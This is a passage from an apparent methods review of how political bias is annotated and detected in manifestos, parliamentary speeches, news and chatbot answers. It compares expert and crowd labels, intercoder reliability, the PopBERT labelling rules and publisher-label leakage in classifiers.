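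The leftward lean of the instruction-tuned models seems fairly solid, since it appears in several model families, with both questionnaires and with most of the openings. The claim that instruction tuning causes the lean is less secure, because the comparison depends on base models that had many answers discarded and whose scores vary widely with the prompt. A score near zero for a base model may mean only that its remaining answers lean in different directions. Small differences between individual models are the least reliable, since uneven discarding alone could produce them.

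All 11 models date from 2023 or early 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. The direction of the result has held up in more recent models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found that those it examined were consistently left-leaning or centrist, with a clear negative bias against right-wing conservative parties. The classifier may be less reliable on newer systems, because it learned to recognize agreement from 1,320 answers by models that few people now use, and newer systems may phrase agreement, doubt and refusal differently. Anyone who wants to use it on a current chatbot should first label a few hundred of that chatbot's answers by hand, including ones on which the classifier is unsure.

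## Party manifestos and speeches coded by political scientists, students and crowds

Political scientists have labelled party manifestos by hand for decades. One of the largest collections belongs to the Manifesto Project, which began in 1979. By 2016 it covered nearly 4,000 manifestos from nearly 1,000 parties in more than 50 countries (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*). Researchers use it to compare parties and to train classifiers. The manifesto tasks Laurer and colleagues used to test their entailment model came from this collection.

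### From a programme to a left-right score

A coder divides the programme into quasi-sentences. The project's instructions define a quasi-sentence as "an argument which is the verbal expression of one political idea or issue". "We will raise pensions and hire more police" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, many of which combine a subject with a position on it. The pledge on pensions goes under "welfare state expansion" and the pledge on police goes under "law and order".

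Most coders are political scientists or political science students, and they work in their own language on a country they know. They study a handbook and take an entry test on a sample text for which the project has a master coding. A coder then usually labels a manifesto alone.

The project's left-right score uses 26 of the categories. Thirteen count as left, among them market regulation, welfare state expansion and peace. Thirteen count as right, among them free enterprise, law and order and traditional morality. If $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of quasi-sentences in the two groups and $N$ is the number in the whole manifesto,

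$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - L}{N}$$

A manifesto with 1,000 quasi-sentences, 300 coded as right and 200 as left, scores 10 on a scale from −100 to 100. If the party adds 500 quasi-sentences on subjects outside the 26 left and right categories, the score drops to 6.7, even though the party's positions have not changed.

The researchers who designed the score sorted the categories into left and right, much as two authors sorted the 89 statements in the chatbot study, so the coders never judge whether a sentence is left or right. Some of the researchers' choices are debatable, such as counting praise for democracy as left but praise for freedom and human rights as right. The score also adds economic and cultural positions together, so calls for higher pensions and calls for more police cancel out.

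### How reliable one trained coder is

Nearly every manifesto has a single coder, so the published data don't show where a second coder would have disagreed. *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2011) reports an experiment in which trained volunteers coded sample manifestos supplied by the project, so that each text had several codings as well as the project's master coding. The experiment measured reliability by comparing the volunteers' codings with one another, and accuracy by comparing them with the master coding. The second comparison also produced a misclassification matrix, a table of how often coders put a sentence from one category into each of the others.

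They concluded that misclassification was a "serious and systemic problem" and that the project should significantly simplify its scheme. Benoit and colleagues later described the agreement in such experiments as low, and blamed the scheme's complexity and the unclear boundaries between many categories. The same three researchers took part in both studies, and the second promoted their own simpler scheme. Volunteers may also take less care than the project's hired coders. The master coding is also a judgement, so a coder who departs from it has not necessarily misread the text.

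A coding mistake's effect on the left-right score depends on which categories the coder mixes up. Choosing "economic planning" instead of "market regulation" leaves the score unchanged, because both count as left-wing. Choosing a category outside the 26 used in the score removes one left-wing sentence. Choosing "free enterprise" moves the score twice as far, because it also adds a right-wing sentence.

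In an invented example, coders place 70 percent of left and right sentences on the correct side, 5 percent on the opposite side and the rest outside the score. They also mistakenly place 10 percent of the sentences that are neither left nor right on the left, and another 10 percent on the right. These last errors cancel, so the observed score is 0.70 − 0.05, or 0.65, times the true one, and the manifesto that should score 10 scores 6.5. If 15 percent of the neutral sentences go to the left and 5 percent to the right instead, it scores only 1.5. Coding errors can therefore move parties' scores towards the centre or to one side. A longer manifesto does not reduce this distortion if the same proportion of its sentences is miscoded.

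### Experts and crowd workers on the same sentences

Benoit and colleagues tested whether untrained people could replace the experts. They divided the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos for the six British elections from 1987 to 2010 into 18,263 ordinary sentences rather than quasi-sentences. Experts and crowd workers received identical instructions to decide whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. They then rated economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social ones on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

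Four to six experts, all either the study's authors or doctoral students in politics at New York University, read each manifesto. They first coded the sentences in their natural order and, about a year later, coded sentences in random order without the party's name. The two rounds gave almost the same party positions, with a correlation of 0.98. In a separate test, though, coders who knew that a sentence came from a Conservative manifesto tended to rate it slightly further to the right, so their labels did not depend only on the text.

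The experts' average positions for whole manifestos correlated with independent expert surveys at 0.91 on economic policy and about 0.8 on social policy, but the experts often disagreed about single sentences. Six experts coded the 5,444 sentences from 1987 and 1997, and all six agreed on the policy area for only 35 percent of them.

Benoit and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 for policy area, but their published counts imply a kappa of about 0.46, with two randomly chosen experts agreeing on 68 percent of sentences. More than nine-tenths of the disagreement was about whether a sentence had any economic or social content. When two experts both labeled a sentence economic or social, they chose the same label 94 percent of the time, and the published figure may describe something closer to this. For direction, Benoit and colleagues report a kappa of 0.56 for left, neutral or right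 and 0.41 for the full five-point scale. They call these estimates rough because experts sometimes rated the same sentence on different scales.

The crowd of 1,488 workers in 49 countries supplied 215,107 judgements through the platform CrowdFlower. The platform gave each worker sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side. To qualify, workers had to label eight of ten test sentences correctly. More test sentences appeared during the job, and the platform removed anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80 percent.

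The experts supplied the answers to the test sentences, and a sentence could serve as a test only if all of them agreed on its policy area and direction. The study therefore shows that a few experts can label clear examples and use them to select a much larger group of workers, but not that a crowd can do without experts. Because workers were selected by this test, their agreement with the experts on easy sentences was by design.

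Experts and crowd workers gave the 18 manifestos very similar positions. Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if two sets of scores are identical, was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy. The crowd's scores also showed Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. Crowd workers used the ends of the scale less often than experts did.

A further test compared crowd workers' scores with speakers' votes instead of expert judgments. The workers read 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on subsidies for uncompetitive coal mines, in six language versions. In every language, their average scores perfectly separated the speakers who later voted for the subsidies from those who voted against. This is strong evidence, but the question was narrow and each speech's score averaged over a dozen or so sentences.

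Crowd workers labelled immigration policy in eight British manifestos within five hours for $360, and their results correlated at 0.96 with an expert survey. Large language models cost even less. But Baumann, Röttger and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) that replacing human labels with model labels led to wrong statistical conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses, even with the best models they tested.

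### Why many weak judgements can match a few strong ones

Suppose each judgement of a sentence contains two errors. One is random and differs from reader to reader, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The other is a bias $b$ that all readers share. The average of $n$ independent judgements then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding readers shrinks the second term but not the first. The scale in the manifesto study runs from −2 to 2. If $\sigma$ is one point and there is no bias, the average of five judgements of one sentence is typically off by $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45 points. For a manifesto of 1,000 sentences with five judgements each, the average of all 5,000 judgements is typically off by only $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014 points.

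To find out how many workers they needed, Benoit and colleagues collected at least 20 judgements for each sentence in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos and drew smaller samples from them. The crowd's estimates became as precise as those of the five or six experts at around 15 judgements per sentence, so it took nearly three crowd judgements to match one from an expert. This is one of the few direct measurements of what expertise adds to political labels, although some of the experts had written the instructions, which probably gave them an advantage. Most of the improvement came with the first five judgements, so the team stopped at five for the other manifestos.

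They also tried a model that corrects for each reader's habits. For reader $i$, sentence $j$ and dimension $d$ (for example, economic left-right), the reader's underlying impression is

$$\mu^*_{ijd} = \chi_{id}\,(\theta_{jd} + \psi_{id})$$

Here $\theta_{jd}$ is the sentence's position, $\psi_{id}$ is the reader's tendency to see everything as further left or right than others do, and $\chi_{id}$ is how strongly the reader responds to differences between sentences. The model treats each sentence's position as the position of its manifesto plus a random deviation. It estimates all these quantities together, so a reader who calls everything right-wing has less influence on the result. Its estimates for the manifestos correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those from simple averaging. The correction made little difference, probably because the entry test had already removed the worst workers and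 because workers saw random sentences, which spread each person's habits over all 18 manifestos.

Neither method can remove a bias that nearly everyone shares. The team found no systematic difference between crowd and expert scores, but both groups could misread the same phrase, which makes the comparison with votes in the coal debate especially useful.

### Single sentences are much harder

A classifier learns from individual sentences, and averaging over a manifesto does not correct their labels. If workers independently label a sentence correctly 70 percent of the time, the majority of five workers is right 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 15 is right 95 percent of the time. Getting 15 judgements for each of 10,000 training sentences would require 150,000 judgements.

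Even that assumes that all sentences are equally hard. On an ambiguous sentence, or one with a reference that most workers miss, each worker might be right only 40 percent of the time. Adding workers then makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. The majority label from five workers is right 32 percent of the time, and from 15 workers only 21 percent.

Benoit and colleagues recommend crowd coding as a quick way to produce training labels for automatic methods, though their evidence is stronger for using crowds to estimate party positions. When a model is trained on thousands of sentences, random mistakes in the labels of similar sentences partly cancel out, but consistent ones do not. Mistakes in test labels, even random ones, distort the measured accuracy. If 16 percent of the test labels are wrong, a model that classified every sentence correctly would appear to be only 84 percent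 accurate. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to collect many judgements for each test sentence and spend the rest on a larger training set with fewer judgements per sentence.

### PopBERT: five political science students and one difficult concept

*PopBERT. Detecting Populism and Its Host Ideologies in the German Bundestag* (Erhard, Hanke and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that detects populist language in German parliamentary speeches. The researchers fine-tuned a large German version of BERT on 8,795 sentences from 2013 to 2021. They chose trained annotators over a crowd, and five coders labelled every sentence.

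The coders were three master's and two bachelor's students in political science. They read literature on populism, trained before and during the coding, and discussed the concepts at length with the researchers. The coding took five and a half months. By the field's usual standards they were expert annotators, though they were not specialists in populism.

The coders looked for anti-elitism, which presents an elite as corrupt, and people-centrism, which presents the people as virtuous. Either label required moralising language. The instructions, in the online appendix by Erhard and colleagues, give "The Merkel dictatorship has made a mistake" as an example of a populist sentence and "The government has made a mistake" as one that is not populist.

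If a sentence had one of these labels, the coders could add a left-wing or right-wing "host ideology". Blaming bankers or speaking for the poor counted as left, and setting the native people against immigrants counted as right. A sentence that simply favoured higher taxes received no ideological label. Erhard and colleagues therefore warn that PopBERT is not a general left-right classifier. The results support this warning, since the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) scored highest on right-wing populism but also second highest on left-wing populism, behind the Left party.

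The table combines the coders' agreement with the model's results, both from the 2023 preprint by Erhard and colleagues. They trained five versions of the model, testing each on a different fifth of the data, and averaged the scores.

| | Sentences marked by at least one coder | Fleiss' kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 3,236 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
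| People-centrism | 1,608 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Left-wing host ideology | 1,393 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Right-wing host ideology | 773 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The final model in the journal article scored almost the same, with an F1 of 0.73 for left-wing and 0.67 for right-wing ideology.

Kappa values this low are surprising after months of training. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence was moralising, and all the coders could give sensible reasons for their choices. The selection of sentences also lowered agreement, because after a first sample the researchers used active learning, deliberately picking sentences that were ambiguous to the model, along with examples of rare labels. They also showed the coders single sentences, and they expect that longer passages would have produced less disagreement. The study had no second group of coders, so it cannot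 show whether people without a political science background would have done worse.

### One vote out of five

Erhard and colleagues counted a sentence as anti-elitist if even one of the five coders had marked it, and applied the same rule to the other labels. The usual method when coders disagree is to take the majority's label, but they argue that populism has no single correct reading and that a majority vote would discard less common but reasonable views.

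This choice has large effects. Calculated from the published totals, sentences in the people-centrism class averaged 1.7 votes out of five, so most coders had typically rejected the label. All five coders agreed on at most a dozen of the 1,608 sentences. Anti-elitism sentences averaged 2.4 votes, and all five coders agreed on about 230 of 3,236.

The rule also changes what the model's output means. If each coder would mark a certain sentence with probability $q$, the probability that at least one of five independent coders marks it is

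$$1 - (1-q)^5$$

A sentence that one coder in five would mark has a 67 percent chance of receiving the label. PopBERT may therefore classify a sentence as people-centric even though four coders out of five would say it isn't. Under a majority rule, the chance would be only about 6 percent.

Erhard and colleagues also trained a model on majority labels, and it did much worse. Its F1 was 0.62 for anti-elitism, 0.38 for people-centrism, 0.35 for left-wing ideology and 0.40 for right-wing ideology. They attribute the lower scores mainly to having fewer positive examples and losing legitimate differences in interpretation.

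The scores are not good evidence that the one-vote labels are more valid. Each model was tested against labels made by its own rule, and F1 tends to be higher when the positive class is larger. Under the one-vote rule, 37 percent of the sentences are labeled anti-elitist, so a program that gave every sentence this label would have an F1 of 0.54. A fair comparison would test both models on the same sentences against the same standard, such as the share of coders who chose each label.

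That share can also replace the yes-or-no label in training. If two of the five coders mark a sentence, the target becomes 0.4, and the loss for an output of $p$ is

$$-\left[0.4 \log p + 0.6 \log (1-p)\right]$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 0.4, so the model learns to predict how divided the coders would be. Erhard and colleagues suggest such "soft labels" for future work and have published every coder's labels, which makes this possible. Discarding disagreement can do harm even in projects with higher kappas. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, criticise researchers who improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disputes arbitrarily and ignore them afterwards. They show that this can severely bias estimates.

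### Checking the model against outside experts

Erhard and colleagues averaged PopBERT's results by party and compared them with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey and the Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.83 for anti-elitism and 0.79 and 0.82 for people-centrism.

These results are encouraging, but they rest on six parties, so a correlation of 0.79 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.98. Averages over tens of thousands of sentences hide errors on individual sentences, as in the manifesto study. A party's role in parliament could also explain part of the match. Coders were told to count moralising attacks on the government as anti-elitism, and opposition parties make more of these attacks. The governing parties scored as the least populist, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by checking whether a party's score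 changes when it enters or leaves government.

A final test used 17 statements, mostly Facebook posts, that other researchers had published as typical examples of populism. PopBERT detected at least one of populism's two core dimensions in 16 of them. Since all 17 were populist, a model that labelled everything populist would have scored 17 out of 17. Adding an equal number of angry posts that experts do not consider populist would make the test more informative.

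## News labelled by trained students and by crowd workers

Unlike parties writing manifestos, news reporters are supposed to keep their positions out of the text, so annotators have to judge indirect signs, such as a loaded word or the choice of whom to quote. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021) argue that this takes experts. Their dataset, BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US news platforms. Crowd workers had already labelled 1,700 of these for an earlier dataset, MBIC, so those sentences have labels from both groups.

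Both datasets record whether a sentence's wording is biased, not whether it leans left or right. "The governor's heartless attack on poor families" and "the governor's reckless handouts to the idle" would both count as biased. "The governor wants to abolish the estate tax" probably would not, although it reports a right-wing policy. A classifier trained on BABE can therefore detect loaded language but not which side it favours.

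### Who the experts were

Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) recruited 784 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, to label the earlier dataset, *MBIC*. Each worker read instructions with examples and answered one question to check their understanding; a wrong answer returned them to the instructions. Each then received 20 sentences, and ten workers judged each sentence. They highlighted any words that induced bias, then labelled the sentence as biased or impartial and as opinionated, factual or mixed. They earned a small bonus for each highlighted word that someone else also picked and paid a small penalty for each word that nobody else picked.

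The BABE annotators answered the same questions, but they were master's students of data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication, not political science, with grades in the top 20 percent. The team defined an expert as someone with at least six months of experience with media bias and enough training to recognise biased wording, distinguish it from merely polarising language and set their own politics aside. The project provided much of this training.

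The students' guidelines were far more detailed than the crowd's, and the team revised them several times after comments from the annotators. In each annotator's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss labels, which everyone had to hand in beforehand so that they could not influence one another. Annotators also had to give reasons for their choices, and the team discarded one person's labels on the basis of those reasons. Eight students labelled the 1,700 MBIC sentences, and five of them also labelled the 2,000 new ones. Each earned 15 euros an hour and labelled about 40 sentences an hour, and the total cost was around 10,000 euros.

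| | Crowd workers, 1,700 sentences | Eight students, same 1,700 sentences | Five students, all 3,700 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements per sentence | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Alpha for biased or not | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Alpha for opinionated, factual or mixed | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sentences labelled biased | 60% | 44% | 49% |

If about half of all votes were "biased", an alpha of 0.21 means that two crowd workers agreed on roughly 60 percent of the sentences, and 0.39 means that two students agreed on roughly 70 percent. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

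Combining several judgements narrows the gap. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of $k$ annotators is if a single annotator has reliability $\alpha$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

The formula gives 0.73 for ten crowd workers and 0.77 for five students. Matching the five students would take about 13 crowd workers, or two and a half per student. That is close to the ratio for British manifestos, where matching one expert judgement took nearly three crowd judgements. The formula doesn't account for errors that most annotators share.

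### What raised the agreement

Spinde and colleagues credit domain knowledge and training, but their design cannot separate these from the other changes. Compared with the crowd, the students had better instructions, regular discussions, hourly pay and a selective admission process. They also had far more practice, since each labelled at least 1,700 sentences. Political similarity may also have helped. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), 44 percent of the MBIC workers were on the left, 27 percent on the right and 29 percent in the centre. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues found that workers with similar views agreed more often, especially liberals. If the eight students were politically more alike than the 784 workers, that alone would have raised their agreement. The study does rule out a political science education as an explanation, because none of the annotators had that background.

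Some of these changes can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. People who discuss examples every week develop shared habits, including wrong ones, and discarding an annotator who can't justify their labels probably removes some disagreement. The students called far fewer sentences biased than the crowd did, but there was no outside standard for judging which group was more accurate. The crowd's bonus scheme may also have encouraged workers to look for bias, since they highlighted 3,283 biased words and the students highlighted 1,530.

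A better design would recruit political science students and crowd workers, train half of each group, and have everyone label the same sentences for the same pay. Researchers could then measure the effect of training separately from the effect of background.

Lazaridou, Löser and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Biased News Articles Leveraging Multiple Human Annotations*, asked eight journalists and two crowds to judge whether whole articles were biased. A crowd on the platform Figure Eight went first and reached an agreement (alpha) of 0.21. The journalists went second and reached 0.59, and a crowd on Mechanical Turk went last and reached 0.66. The team had kept improving the instructions, for example by stressing the difference between a reporter's own toxic language and a report of someone else's. Clearer instructions may therefore have improved agreement more than experience in journalism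 did.

Those three numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the platforms and many of the articles also changed. The crowds also used a five-point scale, on which alpha can count a near miss as partial agreement, while the journalists chose between two labels. When near misses counted as disagreement, the crowds' alphas were 0.14 and 0.44, both below the journalists'.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained the same simple classifier on each group's labels. It reached an F1 of 0.89 with 759 articles labelled by journalists and 0.87 with 1,805 labelled by the Mechanical Turk crowd, so the journalists' labels seem to have been more useful per article. But the researchers tested it on only 237 articles, all chosen from those on which the journalists and the crowd agreed, which left out the disputed articles, where expertise would presumably matter most.

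In *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2021), the lead researcher on BABE concludes that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. The paper proposes an online game in which volunteers label BABE sentences, compare their answers with those of the trained annotators, and then label new sentences. If this works, practice with feedback could replace much of the expensive training.

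### Classifiers trained on BABE

Spinde and colleagues fine-tuned several BERT-style models and tested them on each fifth of the data in turn. On all 3,700 sentences, BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.789 and RoBERTa 0.799. An older method based on word lists and grammatical features reached 0.569.

The best score, 0.804, came from a BERT model with an extra stage of training on about 129,000 headlines. The team labelled each headline by its outlet, as biased if the outlet was partisan and as neutral if it had high journalistic standards. The extra stage improved BERT's score by 0.015, about the size of the standard error, and did not improve RoBERTa's score on the full dataset, so the gains may be partly luck.

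These results don't show that the students' labels produce better classifiers than the crowd's. To test that, the team would have had to train one model on each group's labels for the 1,700 shared sentences and compare both models' output with a third group's labels.

The scores also depend on an unusual mix of sentences. The researchers picked them by hand from articles on controversial topics, and about half were labelled "biased". Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of biased sentences and 20 percent of neutral ones. If half the sentences are biased, 80 percent of its flags are correct. If one in ten is biased, which may be more realistic for ordinary news, 31 percent are correct.

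### Comparing two articles and placing one

*Crossing the Aisle* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 304 news articles and included political direction in the labelling task. The researchers hired six college students majoring in political science, communication and related fields. Three were native English speakers from the United States, and three were international students who had lived there for more than five years. During two weeks of training, each student labelled eight articles and revised the labels after feedback. Individual meetings continued weekly afterwards.

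The articles came in 152 pairs, each covering a single story. When Texas restricted abortion, for example, National Review quoted the governor on the right to life. The Guardian also quoted him, but called the law one of the most extreme in the country and mentioned opposition from doctors and lawyers. The two students who read each pair agreed 90 percent of the time on which article leaned further left, and 84 percent of the time on an article's absolute position on a five-point scale.

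Comparison is easier because annotators don't need to share an idea of where the centre is. Suppose annotator $i$'s impression of article 1 consists of the article's position $\theta_1$, a personal offset $b_i$ and a random error:

$$x_{i1} = \theta_1 + b_i + \varepsilon_{i1}$$

Someone who thinks of The New York Times as centrist will place most articles further right than someone who thinks of it as left-wing. When an annotator compares two articles, this offset cancels out:

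$$x_{i1} - x_{i2} = \theta_1 - \theta_2 + \varepsilon_{i1} - \varepsilon_{i2}$$

The difference contains two random errors instead of one, so comparison works best when the articles are far apart politically. In this study they usually were, because one of the researchers had kept only pairs with significant ideological differences. Each pair had one article labelled left and one labelled right by the ratings site AllSides. Two randomly chosen articles would be harder to order.

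The two percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing produces 50 percent agreement on which of two articles is further left but only 20 percent on a five-point scale, if annotators use all five points equally. After correction for chance, both figures come to 0.80. But Zou and colleagues called in a third annotator only when two scores differed by more than one point, so the 84 percent for absolute position may count neighbouring scores as agreement. Guessing would then give 52 percent, and the corrected figure would be 0.67. The figures show that comparison was easier only if neighbouring scores counted as agreement. Comparison also gives less information, since it can't show whether both articles are on the left.

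The same students, with the same training, agreed much less about single events within the articles, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32. They marked an event as partisan if the outlet had included it to help its own side, as counter-partisan if it worked against that side, and otherwise as neutral. The two annotators often marked different events in the same sentence. When one saw an event as partisan and the other as counter-partisan, Zou and colleagues usually found both readings valid, and a third annotator chose between them. Agreement on whether a sentence contained any partisan or counter-partisan event was higher, at 0.43.

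Models also did poorly on events. The best macro F1 was 0.50, against 0.33 for random guessing, and for counter-partisan events the best score was only 0.20. Models were better at telling left-wing from right-wing articles. RoBERTa reached 0.57, not far above the 0.52 for guessing, but POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa trained further on three million news articles, reached 0.73. Training it to label events at the same time raised its score slightly, to 0.75, but with only 70 test articles, a difference that small could easily be chance.

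### Instructions from a political scientist, labels from linguists

In *Political Ideology and Polarization* (Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues, 2021), a team that included a political science graduate student wrote the labelling manual, and four political science professors from outside the project reviewed it. Three recent linguistics graduates then did most of the labelling, covering 721 paragraphs from 175 articles about the US federal budget, published between 1947 and the mid-1970s.

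The team began with an economic and a social dimension, but found in a pilot on 300 articles that tariffs and foreign trade fitted neither. After consulting senior political scientists, the team added a foreign dimension. A paragraph could be labelled liberal, conservative, neutral or irrelevant on each dimension.

The labels describe the policy under discussion, not the author's opinion of it. Sinno and colleagues cite an article in The Federalist that attacks government-run health care. They count the ideology under discussion as liberal and the author's stance as conservative. A classifier trained on these labels would therefore measure a writer's own leaning poorly.

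The linguists trained on 45 articles, with one group meeting and several one-to-one meetings. They then labelled the remaining articles in pairs, and the third linguist helped settle disagreements. Before any discussion of these articles, alpha was 0.68 for the foreign dimension, 0.44 for the economic one and 0.39 for the social one. The low social score prompted further discussion, after which alpha was 0.53 on another 25 articles. Clear instructions evidently let people without a politics degree label some dimensions fairly consistently, but no political scientists labelled the same paragraphs independently, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have done better.

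The best model, a fine-tuned BERT, had an average macro F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.26 for always choosing the most common label. It scored 0.64 on the economic dimension, 0.52 on the foreign and 0.50 on the social. The foreign labels were the most consistent but had only 266 training paragraphs, compared with 450 for the economic dimension, so the amount of data probably mattered as well as the consistency of the labels. These scores are rough. The social test set had 25 paragraphs, so one mistake changes accuracy by four percentage points.

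Sinno and colleagues also tried training BERT on labels taken from each article's publisher before fine-tuning it on the linguists' labels. The average F1 fell to 0.49. One likely reason is that a single publication, and even a single article, can discuss policies from both sides. In 78 percent of the articles, at least two paragraph labels differed in direction, counting neutral as a direction.

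### How AllSides rates publishers

Researchers still use publisher labels because they are cheap. A common source is AllSides, a US company that places news outlets and individual writers in five categories from Left to Right and scores them from −6 to 6. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's articles, headlines and photos, discuss them and each give a score. In a blind survey, members of the public rate articles without knowing where they came from, and AllSides averages the ratings across political groups. Some outlets have had only an independent review by one person, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. Site visitors can vote on a rating, but their votes can only prompt another review.

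Reviewers rate individual articles mainly as samples of an outlet. Under a method that AllSides (2026) announced in February, six reviewers rate 15 headlines and seven full articles from an outlet, and the average of their ratings determines its score. The first such review moved The Bulwark, a political news site, from Lean Right to Left. A researcher who had used the old rating would have labelled all its articles as right-leaning. The rival company Ad Fontes Media also calculates outlet scores from article scores, according to its *Methodology*. Haider et al. (2026) criticise both companies' ratings as static labels for whole publishers.

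AllSides warns on its page *Media Bias* that an outlet rated Center may run biased articles. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, using articles that people had labelled individually. They warn that articles may not follow their outlet's leaning, and that an outlet may lean differently on different topics.

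A large number of publisher labels doesn't necessarily make up for their errors. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained their classifier on 750,000 articles labelled by publisher, its F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.89 when they trained it on 759 articles labelled by journalists. Its recall was as good, but its precision was only 0.54, so nearly half of the articles it classified as biased were not. The comparison is a little unfair, because the publisher labels marked extremely partisan outlets, whereas the test was for any political bias.

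### When a model recognises the publisher

The best-known demonstration of what can go wrong is *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), for which Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each labelled left, centre or right by AllSides. They chose AllSides because it offered labels for individual articles, yet only 3.1 percent of the articles had a different label from their outlet. Articles may really match their outlets this closely, or AllSides may have given many articles the rating of their outlet or writer, which would fit the method it describes today.

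In either case, a model can learn to recognise the outlet and assign that outlet's usual label. Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets, but habits of phrasing and layout remained. To find out what BERT was learning, they set aside 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. They trained one version of the model on other articles from those 12 outlets and the remaining 61, and another without any articles from the 12.

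BERT's macro F1 on the same test articles was 80.2 out of 100 when the training set included other articles from their publishers, and 35.5 when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 79.8 to 36.8 percent, below the 41.7 percent BERT would have reached by always choosing the most common label. The training set with shared publishers was somewhat larger, with 26,828 articles against 22,969, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

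Baly and colleagues confirmed this explanation by training BERT to identify an article's publisher from among all 73 outlets, which it did correctly 80 percent of the time. Since 97 percent of articles have the same political label as their outlet, a model that only recognised outlets this well would get at least 78 percent of the political labels right, almost matching BERT's earlier accuracy on articles from publishers in its training data. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) found a similar problem in models that detect unreliable news, which can exploit sources that appear in both the training and test data.

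### Making the publisher harder to recognise

Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop the model from relying on the publisher. In adversarial adaptation, they added a second classifier that guesses the outlet from the encoder's output. If $L_y$ is the loss for the political label and $L_m$ the loss for guessing the outlet, the encoder learns by minimising

$$L_y - \lambda L_m$$

The minus sign trains the encoder to produce output that makes the outlet hard to predict, while the added classifier keeps learning to predict it. The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of this term, and 0.7 worked best.

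The other remedy, triplet loss, trains the encoder on groups of three articles about the same topic before fine-tuning. An anchor article comes with a positive example, which has the same political label but a different publisher, and a negative example, which has the same publisher but a different label. If $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the encoder's vectors for the three articles and $D$ is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

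$$L = \max\left(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\ 0\right)$$

The loss is zero only when the positive example is closer to the anchor than the negative one by at least the margin $\epsilon$. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 1.2 to the positive example and 0.9 to the negative one, the loss is 0.8, and training pulls the articles with the same politics together. The model can't solve this task from style alone, because the two articles from the same publisher have to end up further apart than the two with the same politics.

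These triplets depend heavily on a small number of articles whose labels differ from their outlet's. The anchor and the negative example come from the same outlet but have different labels, so at least one of them must be such an article. The dataset contains only 1,080 of these articles, but the team drew 35,017 triplets, so each one appeared in more than 30 triplets on average. If some of their labels were wrong, the model would have learned from the same mistakes many times.

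| BERT's training and information | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test publishers also in the training data | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| New publishers, no remedy | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| New publishers, adversarial adaptation | 43.9 | 46.2 |
| New publishers, triplet loss | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| New publishers, triplet loss and followers' profiles | 64.3 | 72.0 |

Both remedies helped, but even with triplet loss the model misclassified nearly half of the articles from new publishers. The team trained each model only once, and a single outlet made up more than 8 percent of the test set, so small differences between methods may not hold for other outlets.

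The last row of the table adds the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 of each outlet's Twitter followers. These descriptions alone gave an F1 of 60.3, much better than any model that used only the article's text. This makes sense when nearly every article has its outlet's label, because an outlet's audience is good evidence of its leaning. But the prediction then depends on the publisher again, and two opposing articles from the same outlet would have identical follower information. The method also can't be used on a speech or a chatbot's answer, which has no publisher with followers to examine.

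## Reddit posts judged by annotators of different politics

When an unknown author posts on a discussion site, there is no publisher whose rating researchers could look up, so annotators have to judge the post by how it sounds. Annotators with different politics may judge the same post differently. Shen and Rosé (2021) tested this in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?* with posts from Reddit, which is divided into communities called subreddits. They showed crowd workers two posts about the same political subject, such as a politician or party, and asked which more likely came from someone on the left (or, for some pairs, on the right). They also asked the workers about their own politics, how often they read election news and how well they knew Reddit.

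### How the pairs were made

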